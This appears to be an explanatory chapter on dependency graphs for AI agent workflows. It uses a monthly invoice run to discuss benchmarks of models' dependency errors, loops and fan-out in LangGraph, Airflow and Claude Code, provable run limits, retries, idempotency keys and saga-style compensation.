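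A missing arrow can make a plan look better. In the invoice run written in LLMCompiler's notation, F waits for the invoices from C but not for the manager. The critical path is then A → C → D, which takes 20 minutes, and the maximum speed-up rises from 1.13 to 1.3. With three workers, customers would receive their invoices at minute 13, seven minutes before the manager's decision. Wei expects Graph Harness to catch missing dependencies during the run, because the later step would receive incomplete input and fail a check. That wouldn't catch this error, because F has all the input it needs to send the invoices.

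Other missing arrows may go unnoticed for months. Without B → C, the critical path is still 23 minutes. With two workers, the exchange rates arrive at minute 1 and the agent starts computing the invoices at minute 4. The run therefore works as intended until the exchange-rate service takes more than four minutes to respond.

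## How accurately do language models draw the dependencies?

Researchers measure how often a planner omits arrows by comparing its graphs with reference graphs for the same requests. Most published scores are for models that newer ones have replaced, so they are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often the best current models make them.

### Comparing a graph with a reference

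The comparison starts by matching the steps, because a model may write "email the invoices" where the reference has "send invoices". *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model to convert each step's text into a vector. Two steps can match only if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.6, and an algorithm then pairs the steps one to one to maximize the total similarity.

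With the steps paired, a program can compare the arrows. Precision, P, is the share of the generated arrows that also appear in the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference arrows that the model drew. An unnecessary arrow lowers precision and a missing one lowers recall. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. The same formula works for steps. Exact match is stricter and counts a graph only if all its steps and arrows are right. (These measures also suit dependencies that software recovers from the record of a finished run, which *SearchAtlas* (2026) compares with 100 human-checked graphs and Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, labels as observed, declared or inferred.)

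Qiao and colleagues use two other scores. For the sequence score, a program puts the model's steps in a single list and finds the longest part that agrees with an order the reference permits, skipping steps where necessary. For the graph score, the program looks for the largest set of matched steps with exactly the same arrows between them in both graphs. If that set has k steps, precision is k divided by the number of generated steps, and recall is k divided by the number of reference steps.

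Suppose the reference for the invoice run has the original five arrows plus C → F, because the agent needs the computed invoices to send them. Two planners list all six steps in a correct order, but each omits one arrow.

| Measure | Plan without C → F | Plan without D → F |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for steps | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sequence score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision of arrows | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall of arrows | 0.83 | 0.83 |
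| F1 for arrows | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Graph score | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Exact match | No | No |
| Can invoices go out before the manager decides? | No | Yes |

The first omission doesn't change the permitted orders, because F still waits for C through D. The second lets the agent send invoices that nobody has approved, yet both plans get the same scores. If the second planner made this mistake every month, its average F1 for arrows would be 0.91. Every plan would lack the most important arrow, but someone who saw only the average might expect an occasional slip.

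An average is also a poor guide to how many graphs are entirely right. If a planner gets each arrow right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of a six-arrow graph right about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶). With 20 arrows, that falls to about 36 percent.

Running the plan might not expose the error either. If the manager eventually approved the invoices, every customer would have received the right one, and a test of the final result would pass. To catch the error, the test would have to compare when the invoices were sent with when the manager made the decision.

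### Sequences are easier than graphs

WorFBench, Qiao and colleagues' benchmark, has 2,146 test tasks, including function calls, reasoning problems, simulated household jobs and everyday questions such as how to pack a bag for a long flight. GPT-4 drew the arrows in the reference graphs, working from lists of steps that came mostly from known solutions. A program discarded the roughly 30 percent of graphs whose arrows didn't fit the order of the list, and people checked the test set.

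The program couldn't have caught a missing arrow, because a graph that fits the list still fits it with an arrow removed. Some of the reference arrows are also debatable. In one example, a user asks whether two email addresses are disposable and which mail servers handle them. In the reference graph, each server lookup waits for the disposability check on the same address, although it doesn't use the check's result. A model that ran all four steps in parallel would lose points for what is arguably a better plan.

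In results from 2024, Qiao and colleagues found that every model did worse on graphs than on sequences. GPT-4 scored 67.3 on sequences and 52.5 on graphs. The gap was smallest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 14 points, and largest for GLM-4-9B, at 20. The models did better when they were given the correct steps and asked only for the arrows between them, but their graphs were still unsatisfactory. All of these models have since been superseded.

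Part of the gap comes from how the scores are calculated. In the invoice example, one missing arrow leaves the sequence score at 1 but lowers the graph score to 0.83, a gap of 17 points. GPT-4's gap of 15 points could therefore reflect only about one wrong arrow per six-step plan, though the example also shows that one wrong arrow can cause serious trouble.

Training on example tasks improved scores much more on similar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. After training on WorFBench's examples, the small model Qwen-2-7B's graph score rose from 43.7 to 70.4 on the kinds of tasks in its training. On unfamiliar database tasks, its score rose only from 39.7 to 48.7, while GPT-4 scored 54.4 without that training. Qiao and colleagues attribute most planning errors to a lack of knowledge about the environment. This seems especially plausible for ordering dependencies, since a model can't learn one company's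 approval rules from other companies' workflows.

A later comparison found that GPT-4o, another superseded model, chose steps more accurately than it drew the arrows between them. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, tested it on 500 everyday requests for services such as shopping and web search. When it wrote the whole plan at once, its F1 was 97.1 percent for steps and 84.2 percent for arrows, and 72.8 percent of the graphs were exactly right. When it built the plan piece by piece in the style of ReAct, its F1 was 96.6 percent for steps and 57.0 percent for arrows, and 45.2 percent of the graphs were exactly right.

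### Dependencies the model has to infer

A published benchmark may leak into a model's training data, so a good score can reflect memory rather than skill. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell et al., 2025) avoids this with FuncBenchGen, a program that generates new functions with random names for every test. Each function accepts certain types of value and returns one value. These types imply a dependency graph, which the model never sees. The model must find the value of a target variable by calling the functions in a workable order, and a function given the wrong inputs returns a wrong number without any warning.

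The test therefore measures whether the model's calls follow the dependencies in the hidden graph, and the model doesn't draw a graph itself. Maekawa and colleagues varied the graph's depth, which is the number of arrows in its longest chain. With ten required functions, a depth of 1 means that nine functions feed directly into the tenth, and a depth of 9 means that all ten form a single chain.

In tests with ten functions, GPT-5 found the right value nearly 90 percent of the time at a depth of 1, but less than 30 percent of the time at depths between 4 and 8. It did slightly better near the maximum depth than in the middle, probably because a single chain offers fewer ways to go wrong. Longer jobs were also harder. Across all depths, GPT-5 succeeded in 72.5 percent of tests with five required functions, 38.2 percent with ten and 15.0 percent with 20. Many tests included irrelevant functions,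 which hurt performance most when they could accept the output of a relevant one.

In about 80 percent of its errors, GPT-5 tried to use a value it hadn't obtained yet, like computing the invoices before the exchange rates arrive. In the rest, it used a wrong value. It almost never called a function that didn't exist or supplied the wrong number of inputs.

Some of these failures had more to do with memory than with understanding the dependencies. When each function also returned a list of all the values obtained so far, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5 to 81.3 percent in tests with five required functions, although the list contained nothing new. LLMCompiler's placeholders should prevent some of these errors, as long as the model refers to the right task.

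GPT-5 was the strongest model in the test, but newer models have replaced it, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. The drop in accuracy with depth is more likely to persist in some form, because at each additional level a model can make another mistake that affects everything after it.

### Correct calls and successful runs

A model can choose the right tools and still fail to connect them. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tested small models on NESTful, a benchmark in which later calls use the outputs of earlier ones. Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 0.979 for choosing functions, but its full sequence of calls matched the reference in only about 25 percent of cases. When its calls were executed, it succeeded on about 35 percent of the tasks. At least about 10 percent of its runs therefore succeeded with a sequence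 that differed from the reference, so requiring an exact match with one reference can be too strict.

*MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is more lenient. It tests models on 1,509 requests for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. For jobs with several steps, its graph measure compares only the last steps of the generated plan with those of the reference. This leniency makes sense because one model may give two addresses directly to a route planner, while another converts them to coordinates first. But a plan can end correctly and still lack an earlier step. If a user wanted a chart of the fastest-rising shares on four stock exchanges, a plan that left out London would still end with the chart.

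Fan and colleagues also compare how often the models' calls were correct with how often they succeeded on the first attempt. In browser tasks, Qwen3-coder scored 88.7 percent for correctness and 29.3 percent for success. In file-system tasks, Qwen2.5-max scored 94.2 and 88.7 percent. The difference depends heavily on the tools, since an outside service can fail even when the call is correct. Both models date from 2025 and have been superseded.

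The harm from a wrong arrow depends on how the system uses the graph. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested this with graphs of reasoning steps in which an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, had drawn the arrows. About 96 percent of the graphs passed checks of their form, and the experiment used 446 that passed but still differed from the reference. Replacing the correct arrows with the generated ones barely changed the F1 score of the final results when the graph was only text in a prompt (0.622 to 0.620), but lowered it from 0.657 to 0.599 when a statistical method used the arrows in its calculations. Software that follows the graph keeps steps in order more reliably, but it also follows the wrong arrows.

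### When the graph is given

In OrchBench, Ren and colleagues give the model a finished graph and ask it to assign the steps to agents, so the scores don't measure how accurately a model draws arrows. Wherever an arrow connects steps that belong to different agents, the plan must include a transfer of information and specify how much of it to keep. For example, if one agent computes the invoices and another posts them to the ledger, the plan needs a transfer along C → E.

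With graphs of 10 steps, each of the nine models omitted between 0 and 0.43 transfers per plan on average. The models differed much more at 100 steps, where Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted 0.07 transfers per plan, Claude Opus 4.8 omitted 0.75, GPT-5.5 omitted 6.32 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini omitted 22.7. At 1,000 steps, Gemini included every transfer, while Claude Opus 4.8 omitted about 872, more than half of those it needed. Stronger models have since replaced these too, but the results show that a model can include almost every transfer in a small graph and still omit many in a large one.

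In the simulator, a missing transfer halves the quality of what the earlier step contributes to the later one. For graphs of 100 steps, Gemini's plans scored 0.247 higher than Doubao's on quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.011 higher without this penalty. It therefore matters whether missing transfers do similar damage in real runs.

To check the simulator, Ren and colleagues had Claude Code carry out tasks with six of the models. The simulated scores correlated with the quality of the real results (r = 0.816, p = 0.047). This is encouraging, but six models are very few. Leaving out Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini lowered the correlation to 0.421. Leaving out GLM-5.1 raised it to 0.949, and this was the only one of the six leave-one-out correlations that was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The simulator also failed to predict how long the real runs took, so its speed scores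 are useful for comparing plans but not for forecasting a finishing time.

Ren and colleagues tested the effect of missing transfers more directly in a second experiment. They used the simulator to choose at most one transfer to add to each plan for 20 tasks, and changed nothing else. The average score in real runs rose from 3.754 to 4.150 out of 5. The size of the gain is uncertain because one model ran the tasks and another from the same family graded them, but the result suggests that a single missing transfer can noticeably worsen a plan's output.

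### Can software repair the graph?

The simplest repairs correct the form of a plan. *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) describes a system that requires an agent, a list of dependencies and an expected output for each task. Like the execution harness of Joshi and colleagues, the system checks the form of each plan before the run and returns any errors to the planner.

Ozaki and Patel checked 141 plans for industrial maintenance from each of five models, with and without this process. The share of valid plans rose from 69.5 to 100 percent with Llama 4 Maverick and from 94.3 to 100 percent with IBM's Granite 4. With gpt-oss-120b it rose from 2 percent to only 17 percent, and the two Mistral models didn't improve. The invoice plan without D → F would also count as valid.

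SPIN also tries to avoid unnecessary work. It considers longer and longer portions of the plan, starting from the first task. One model predicts the outcome of each portion, and another judges whether that outcome would be enough to answer the user. Across 261 scenarios, the number of tasks executed fell from 1,061 to 623, while the average share of tasks accomplished rose from 63.8 to 70.6 percent. That share includes only tasks the system ran, so it can rise simply because the system skips tasks that would have failed.

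Stopping early can also skip useful steps. Ozaki and Patel acknowledge that SPIN may treat a safeguard as redundant, and SPIN didn't clearly reduce failures to verify results or to ask for clarification. If the ledger entry came last in the invoice plan, the system might stop once the customers had their invoices, without updating the ledger.

On 18 tasks from another benchmark, MCP-Bench, the score for awareness of dependencies rose from 2.39 to 3.49 with gpt-oss-120b and from 2.28 to 2.63 with Llama 4 Maverick. The gains are promising, but they come from few tasks, and the scores don't show which missing arrows, if any, SPIN helped to find.

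GNNVerifier examines the content of a plan as well as its form. Hao and colleagues damage correct graphs by replacing tools and by deleting or merging steps. They use the damaged graphs to train a graph neural network, a model that processes each step together with its neighbours in the graph. The network rates the whole plan and estimates the risk of an error at each step and arrow. If the overall rating is low, a language model may replace a risky step or insert a new one along a risky arrow. The system keeps the new plan only if its rating is higher.

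When GPT-4o wrote each whole plan at once, the share of exactly correct graphs rose from 34.2 to 43.8 percent on requests involving AI models and from 72.8 to 78.8 percent on everyday requests. With the piece-by-piece planner, the share on everyday requests rose from 45.2 to 76.4 percent. This last gain is puzzling because the permitted edits only replace or insert steps, yet F1 for steps stayed at 96.6 percent.

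Asking the model to review its own plan worked much less well. When GPT-4o revised plans it had written in a single pass, without any specific feedback, F1 for arrows fell on three of the four sets of requests, including a drop from 84.2 to 60.1 percent on the everyday requests. Self-review is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check, at least with a model of that generation.

GNNVerifier would also be poorly suited to finding the missing approval arrow. The network estimates risks only for arrows already in the plan, so D → F would have no estimate. Even if the overall rating were low, the language model could insert or replace a step, but it couldn't add an arrow from the manager's decision to sending the invoices.

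## What happens when the work needs branches, loops or an unknown number of steps?

A fixed acyclic graph lists every step before the run and allows each one to happen once. The invoice run doesn't quite fit. The manager may refuse to approve the invoices, and the graph has no step for a refusal. The agent may have to correct the invoices several times, but an arrow back to an earlier step would create a cycle. And "send invoices" means one email per customer, and nobody knows the number of customers until the export in step A finishes.

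Developers can handle all of this, but the reviewer usually knows less before the run as a result.

### When the manager refuses

The arrow D → F makes sending wait for the manager's decision. Even if the manager refuses, D has finished, so F becomes ready. A conditional edge solves this by choosing the next step based on the result of the last one. Approval could lead to F, and refusal could lead to a step that corrects the invoices.

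LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs, has conditional edges. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, the developer writes a function that reads the run's current data and returns the name of the next step. Before the run, a reviewer can see the possible routes but not which one the run will take. The reviewer can still check the rule for choosing a route if the function is ordinary code, but there is no exact rule to check if the function uses a language model to choose.

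LangChain warns developers not to give one step both a fixed edge and a conditional edge, because the run can then follow both. Suppose a developer adds a route for refusals but forgets to delete the original arrow from D to F. After a refusal, the agent would start correcting the invoices and send the uncorrected ones at the same time. A reviewer could easily miss this because the correct drawing also has an arrow from D to F.

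A LangGraph step can also set which step runs next while it updates the data. LangGraph draws the arrows from such a step using a list of permitted destinations that the developer writes in the code, so the drawing leaves out any destination missing from that list.

### Repeating a step until it passes

Suppose the agent computes the invoices again after each refusal, up to three times in total. Bounded unrolling turns this loop into an acyclic graph by copying the repeated steps:

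C1 → D1 → C2 → D2 → C3 → D3

Each decision has one conditional edge to F and another to the next copy of C, except that a third refusal ends the run. The reviewer can see all four possible outcomes, which are approval in the first, second or third round, and no approval. The reviewer can also use the durations to calculate the longest possible running time. Each round takes 6 minutes of computing and 10 of deciding, so a run with k rounds takes 4 + 16k + 3 minutes if the invoices go out. One round therefore takes 23 minutes in total, and three rounds take 55, which is the limit.

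With 20 rounds, the drawing would need 40 boxes. A loop node replaces them with one box, such as "compute invoices and get approval, at most 20 rounds". The graph around the box stays acyclic, and the limit on rounds still gives a maximum running time. But the reviewer has to look inside the box to see what repeats. If the ledger step is still attached to C, for example, the agent will post every rejected version to the ledger. Moving that step after the approval fixes this.

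LangGraph also allows an actual cycle, with an edge from D back to C. LangChain's *Use Graph API* describes ending a loop with either a condition in the graph or a recursion limit. The limit is 10,007 super-steps by default, and steps that run in parallel count as one super-step. If an agent writes a draft and then a program checks it, each round takes two super-steps, so the default allows about 5,000 drafts. That will eventually stop a runaway loop, but it's far too high to help someone estimate the cost. Developers can set a lower limit.

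### One email per customer

Fan-out means running one step many times in parallel, once for each item in a list. Apache Airflow's *Dynamic Task Mapping* describes a workflow engine in which the developer declares the sending step once, as a template. When the list of invoices is ready, Airflow's scheduler creates one copy of the step for each invoice. Before the run, a reviewer can know which step will repeat and what has to happen before it, but not how many emails will go out or who will receive them.

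By default, though, Airflow creates at most 1,024 copies, and a longer list makes the task that produced it fail. With 1,500 customers, the run would fail before anyone received an email. The limit wouldn't catch a smaller mistake. If the company has 400 customers and the export lists each of them twice, the 800 emails are still within the limit. Catching this requires a separate check on the length of the list.

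A developer can also limit how many copies run at once. If n emails take t seconds each and p can be sent at once, sending them all takes about ⌈n/p⌉ × t seconds, where the brackets mean rounding up. If 16 are sent at once and each takes 6 seconds, 400 emails take 150 seconds and 1,024 take 384. The reviewer can calculate the maximum time before the run, but has to guess n to estimate the actual time.

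The way the developer groups the steps affects how far a mistake can spread. Suppose sending an invoice consists of creating a PDF and emailing it. If Airflow expands these as two separate steps, no email goes out until every PDF exists. If the developer puts them in a mapped group, each email waits only for its own PDF. The group is faster, but if the 200th PDF reveals a layout fault, many customers may already have received a faulty invoice.

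LangGraph supports fan-out through Send, which starts a copy of a step for each item and gives each copy its own input. The copies run in parallel within one super-step, so the recursion limit, which counts super-steps, doesn't restrict their number.

The number of customers in the invoice run is unknown before the run, but the agent has computed the invoices by the time the manager decides. The approval request can therefore include the number of emails and the total amount. A reviewer can approve the template before the run, and the manager can approve the actual list during it.

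### Nested workflows and replanning

A step can contain a whole workflow, which keeps the outer graph short. If the inner workflow already exists, the reviewer can inspect it before the run. In LangGraph, however, a step inside a nested graph can send the run directly to a step in the parent graph, so a reviewer who reads only the outer graph may miss a route. Airflow is stricter and doesn't allow fan-out inside a mapped group, partly because this would complicate the interface.

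Replanning, or changing the remaining steps after some have run, leaves the reviewer with the least information. If the manager replies that customers in one region should get a discount, the agent may need steps that nobody had thought of. Before the run, the reviewer can know only the initial plan and the rules for changing it.

Wei's Graph Harness makes those rules strict. When a step fails, the system must first retry it, then change its configuration, and only then request a new version of the plan. But a version fixes only its steps and arrows, and a step's configuration includes its action. The system could therefore change what the "send invoices" step does without creating a new version for anyone to approve.

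### A program that generates the steps

The scripts that Claude Code's model writes to coordinate other agents are JavaScript programs, which Anthropic calls dynamic workflows. They also store the agents' intermediate results. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts that run tens to hundreds of agents in one session. A simplified script for checking and sending the invoices could look like this:

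```
let invoices = await agent("Compute the invoices")
for (let i = 0; i < 3; i++) {
  const check = await agent("Check these: " + invoices)
  if (check === "pass") break
  invoices = await agent("Correct these: " + invoices)
}
await pipeline(customers, c => agent("Email invoice to " + c))
```

The `agent` function starts one agent, and `pipeline` starts one for each item in a list. If the invoices fail all three checks in this script, the loop ends and the agents email them anyway. A summary such as "compute, check, send" would not show this serious mistake, so a reviewer would have to read the code to notice it.

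The reviewer can also work out how many agents the script might start. The script needs one agent to compute the invoices, up to six for the checks and corrections, and one per customer, so at most 407 for 400 customers. Agentic AI's *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* lists limits of 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run, as of mid-2026. With 1,200 customers, the run could stop partway through the emails, which is worse than Airflow's failure before the first email.

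Some of the other controls are only advisory. A user can choose a size guideline for workflows, but the model may exceed it if the task needs more agents. Claude Code also warns the user when a run schedules more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but doesn't pause the run. A user who wants a real limit can set a token budget in the prompt.

Anthropic prevents the script from reading the clock or generating random numbers so that a relaunched run makes the same calls to agents. The steps the script takes therefore depend on its code, its input and what the agents return. The agents' answers are still unpredictable, and the script can insert them into the instructions for later agents.

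The table compares what a reviewer can learn from a graph, a template and a program.

| What the reviewer approves | Known before the run | Unknown until the run |
|---|---|---|
| Graph with three copied rounds and a fixed customer list | Every possible step and route | The route taken and the output of each step |
| Template with limits | Which steps can repeat, their order, and the maximum number of copies and rounds | The actual number of copies and rounds, and the recipients |
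| Program | The code and the limit on agents | The branches taken, the number of agents and some of their instructions |

A template suits the invoice run best because the steps are the same every month and only the numbers change. A program can handle more unusual jobs, but the reviewer has to be able to read code and think through what happens when a check keeps failing.

### Limits that can be proved before the run

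If many steps can repeat, a reviewer may want to know the most work a run could do. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves such a limit for a graph in which every step is a loop. In each loop, a worker, usually an agent, attempts the step, and a separate checker called a gate inspects the result. The worker tries again until the gate accepts the result or the attempts run out. The worker can't edit the gate, and claiming to have finished has no effect.

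If a step runs out of attempts, the system may carry out a repair. It returns to an earlier step and repeats that step and everything that depends on it, with a fresh set of attempts for each. Let m_v be the number of attempts that step v may use in each round, and R the number of repairs allowed in the whole run. The total number of attempts is then at most

(R + 1) × Σ m_v

where Σ m_v is the sum over all steps. The developer declares all these numbers in a file, so a reviewer can calculate the limit before the run.

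The proof uses two counts, the repairs left and the attempts left. Each attempt lowers the number of attempts left. A repair can raise that number again, but it uses up one repair, and repairs are never restored. The run must therefore stop. It has at most R + 1 rounds, each with at most Σ m_v attempts, which gives the formula.

Suppose the invoice run allows three attempts each for A and B, four for C, and one each for E and F. That makes 12 attempts per pass, and two repairs can add two more passes, so the limit is 36. If a failure in F leads back to C, A and B don't run again, and the true maximum is 24. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the higher figure because it can be calculated without analyzing the graph. Each repair that starts at C also repeats the ledger step, so the run could post the invoices three times even though that step is limited to one attempt per pass.

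The proof depends on three assumptions. The limit on repairs must apply to the whole run, because otherwise a repair could restore the budget that limits it. Every call to a worker or gate must end. And no step may stay paused waiting for a person, so the proof doesn't cover the invoice run until the manager decides. Wei's design instead cancels a step if the person doesn't respond in time.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that a run lasts at most its declared time limit plus the gate's timeout, since the system never interrupts a check. In the released software the two are equal, so a run with a 10-minute limit can take up to 20 minutes. Neither proof gives a limit in dollars, and declaring a token budget is optional.

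A declared limit is also useless unless the software enforces it. All 69 loops in the paper's catalogue declared a time limit, but the software originally checked it only between attempts, so one loop with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt. When Bhardwaj and colleagues corrected this, they found that 65 of the loops allowed only 60 seconds for ten attempts, although a real agent typically needed 48 seconds for one. Because the limits had never taken effect, nobody had noticed that they were unrealistic.

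Even when the limits work, they ensure only that a workflow stops, not that it finishes properly. During the research, one loop used all its attempts and stopped on every run because the agent was returning empty output. This was consistent with the proof, but no work got done. The invoice run could also stop after posting to the ledger and before sending anything. Soundness would rule this out, because a sound workflow can finish properly from any state it can reach. However, no general procedure can decide whether a workflow is sound if its repairs restore used-up budgets.

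A run can be wrong even if every gate accepts the result. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their gates, the gates rejected every deliberately ruined file in the original tests. But they accepted 14 of 60 files in a new set, where the files kept their structure but lost their content.

### Should the plan be allowed to change?

Wei makes the best case for fixed plan versions. They let a manager compare the log with the approved version. They also keep a check of the graph valid after the run starts, because nobody can add a route around the manager without creating a new version.

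The evidence for this is mostly theoretical. Wei reports runaway recovery loops in three of four graph-based projects, which tend to have flexible control flow, and in none of seven state-machine projects, which have explicit rules for moving between states. But the sample is small, and Wei acknowledges that the classification was subjective.

The case for flexibility is that people can't foresee everything a job will need. Anthropic argues that a workflow written in advance tends to be generic because it has to cover every edge case, whereas a model can now write one for the particular job. It can also keep starting agents until they find no more errors, rather than stop after a fixed number of passes. Wei concedes that a fixed graph is a poor fit for open-ended research, for an outage where the repair depends on the diagnosis, and for creative work that goes through revisions. Anthropic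 acknowledges that dynamic workflows often use more tokens, and it supports its case with examples rather than a controlled comparison.

In practice, the two sides differ less than they seem to. A Claude Code script can take different branches, but the user can save it, compare it with an earlier script and run it again. Wei describes LangGraph as a system in which steps and arrows can change during a run. But according to LangChain's documentation, the developer fixes them when building the graph, and the flexibility comes from conditional edges, Send and similar features.

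The plan can still change while a run is paused. LangGraph resumes a paused run on the most recently compiled version of the graph. If the manager takes four hours to decide and a developer changes the graph in the meantime, the invoices go out under the new version. Apache Airflow's *Dag Bundles* explains that a workflow stored in a Git repository can use the same code for the whole run, while one in the default local folder always uses the latest code. A reviewer who wants a fixed plan therefore has to check how the system stores it.

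A company can fix the steps for some parts of a job and let the agent choose them for others. If an exchange rate is missing, the agent can search for it in whatever way works, because a failed search does little harm. The steps from the manager's decision to the emails are known in advance and hard to undo, so it makes sense to fix those.

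## What does the graph say about failure?

Suppose the company has 500 customers this month, and "send invoices" (step F) stops with an error after 300 emails. The agent has already posted all 500 invoices to the ledger. The graph shows which steps F had to wait for, but not what should happen next, and there are at least six options.

| Response | Effect on the customers | What the system needs |
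|---|---|---|
| Stop | 200 have no invoice | Someone who notices |
| Skip F and continue | 200 have no invoice, and the run may look complete | A rule that F is optional |
| Retry F | 300 may receive a duplicate | A way to recognise invoices it has already sent |
| Run an alternative, such as posting paper invoices | The other 200 receive theirs late | A second method and a list of who is missing |
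| Compensate | 300 receive a message withdrawing their invoice | Steps that offset the emails and the ledger entries |
| Ask a person | Depends on the answer | Someone with the authority to decide, and a time limit |

The best choice depends on why F failed. If the email service was down for a minute, it makes sense to send the remaining invoices. If the agent stopped because the exchange rates were wrong, sending them would make things worse.

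### Rules that accompany the arrows

The arrow D → F means that F waits for D, but it doesn't show whether D has to succeed. In Airflow, each task has a trigger rule that sets this. According to Astronomer, a company that hosts Airflow, a task runs by default only if all the tasks directly before it succeeded. Astronomer also lists rules that run a task once those tasks have finished, whatever the result (`all_done`), or when at least one has failed (`one_failed`).

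Suppose the company adds a step G after F to close the month's billing. The graph has the same arrow F → G whichever rule decides when G runs. Under the default rule, G doesn't run if F fails. Under `all_done`, G runs anyway and closes the month with 200 invoices missing. Under `one_failed`, G runs only if something went wrong, which would suit a step that alerts the accounts department.

Airflow also has a `fail_fast` setting for the whole graph. When it is on, a single failure makes Airflow immediately mark the running tasks as failed and skip those that haven't started. If the approval request crashed at minute 11, Airflow would interrupt the ledger step halfway through.

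Some agent frameworks include failure rules in the plan. PtcRunner, a software library that runs plans written by a language model, gives each task an `on_failure` field with four values: stop, skip, retry or replan. Other fields set the maximum number of retries and whether a failure ends the whole plan, but none describes a compensating step.

A PtcRunner task can also include a check of its output. If the model writes an invalid check, PtcRunner removes it with a warning and still runs the plan. A reviewer who read the model's original plan might therefore rely on a check that never runs.

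A step can also fail by never finishing, so engines use timeouts. Temporal's *Activity Definition*, part of the documentation for a workflow engine, explains that the engine can't detect when the program running a step has crashed, so it waits for a time limit to pass. With a short limit, the engine can respond to a crash sooner. But if F normally takes three minutes and the limit is two, the engine could start a second attempt while the first is still sending emails.

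### Retrying without sending duplicates

A step is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a customer's balance to 50 dollars is idempotent, but adding 50 dollars to it isn't. Sending an invoice isn't either, and a customer who receives two may pay twice.

A retry repeats the whole step, as Temporal points out, so how the developer divides the work determines what runs again. If F is a single step, a retry starts again with the first customer, and 300 people receive a duplicate. If each email is a separate step, only the failed ones run again. Even then, the program may send invoice 301 and crash just before it reports success. The engine has no record of the email, so it runs the step again and the customer receives a second copy.

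An idempotency key can prevent this. The key is a unique identifier sent with each request, such as `2026-12/customer-301`, and the receiving service ignores a second request with the same key. This works only if the email service checks the keys.

The key also has to stay the same on every attempt. AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, which documents its tools for long-running workflows, advises developers to generate a random key inside a recorded step. Otherwise, the workflow generates a new key when it restarts, and the service treats the repeated request as new.

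Language models make it harder to keep keys stable. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a design that computes the key from the agent, the type of action, the content of the request and the time period. If a model words the email differently on the second attempt, the key changes and the customer gets two invoices. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which each tool specifies which inputs determine the key, so the key could depend on only the customer and the month. By default, that design recognises duplicates for only 24 hours, so a retry two days later would send the invoice again.

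Without keys, an agent can search the sent mail before it retries. This helps, but the results may be out of date. In the simulated mail tool in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), they lag by 120 seconds. The paper also proves that waiting can't solve the problem completely. For the first ten minutes, an agent can't distinguish a lost email from one that is delayed for much longer than that. So if it always finishes the job within ten minutes when the first email is lost, it is certain to send a duplicate when the email is only delayed. With a key, the agent can safely repeat the request until it gets a confirmation.

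If a duplicate would be worse than a missing invoice, the developer can turn retries off and use an AWS setting that records the start of a step before running it. If a crash interrupts the step, the software reports the interruption instead of running the step again. Together, these measures limit each email to one attempt. "At most once" describes the result more accurately than AWS's "exactly once", since the crash may come after the start is recorded but before the email is sent.

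### Undoing steps that have finished

Sometimes a job can't continue, and the company wants to undo what the agent has already done. The standard method comes from databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, dealt with transactions that take hours or days and block other users from the data they need. They proposed splitting each one into a sequence of smaller transactions, T1 to Tn, and called the sequence a saga. Every transaction except the last has a compensating transaction, so T1 has C1, T2 has C2, and so on. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

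- T1, T2, ..., Tn
- T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1, for some j from 0 to n − 1

In other words, either the whole saga succeeds or the system compensates for the finished part in reverse order.

Compensation offsets an effect without necessarily restoring the earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a transaction reserves a seat on a flight. To cancel the reservation, the system has to subtract one from the current number of reservations, because restoring the old number could leave out bookings other passengers made in the meantime.

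In the invoice run, the agent could compensate for the ledger step with reversing entries. F is harder because it stopped partway through, and nobody can erase 300 emails the way a database erases the changes of an unfinished transaction. Each email would have to count as its own transaction, with a withdrawal notice as its compensation, so undoing the run would take 300 more emails.

Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe forward recovery, in which the system continues from a saved point instead of going back. If the invoices are correct, sending the other 200 is better than withdrawing the 300 already sent.

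Some actions have no compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of firing a missile. They suggest that a second letter can explain a mistaken first one, and a message to the bank can stop a cheque, but these only limit the damage. Oxide, a computer manufacturer, describes how its own software handles a disk deletion that fails partway. The compensating step marks the disk as faulty rather than restoring it, because other steps have already made it unusable.

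A compensating transaction can also fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing an alternative version or having a programmer repair the failed one. They admit manual repair isn't elegant, but it is practical because a saga doesn't lock any data while it waits.

A task graph can help determine the order of compensations. *SagaLLM* (2025), which applies sagas to language-model agents, describes a system that uses the dependency graph to run compensations in sequence. If the company found that the rates were wrong after every email had gone out, the agent could follow the arrows backwards from F and E. No path connects these two steps, so the graph allows the agent to start by either withdrawing the emails or reversing the ledger entries.

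The graph doesn't contain the compensating steps that would offset earlier tool calls. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that, for each call, a system has to find an operation that offsets it and the inputs for that operation. To reverse a ledger entry, for example, the agent may need the entry number that the ledger returned. According to *POLAR* (2026), earlier agent systems, including SagaLLM, don't show the recovery path in advance, so a reviewer can audit a rollback only after it has run. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism.

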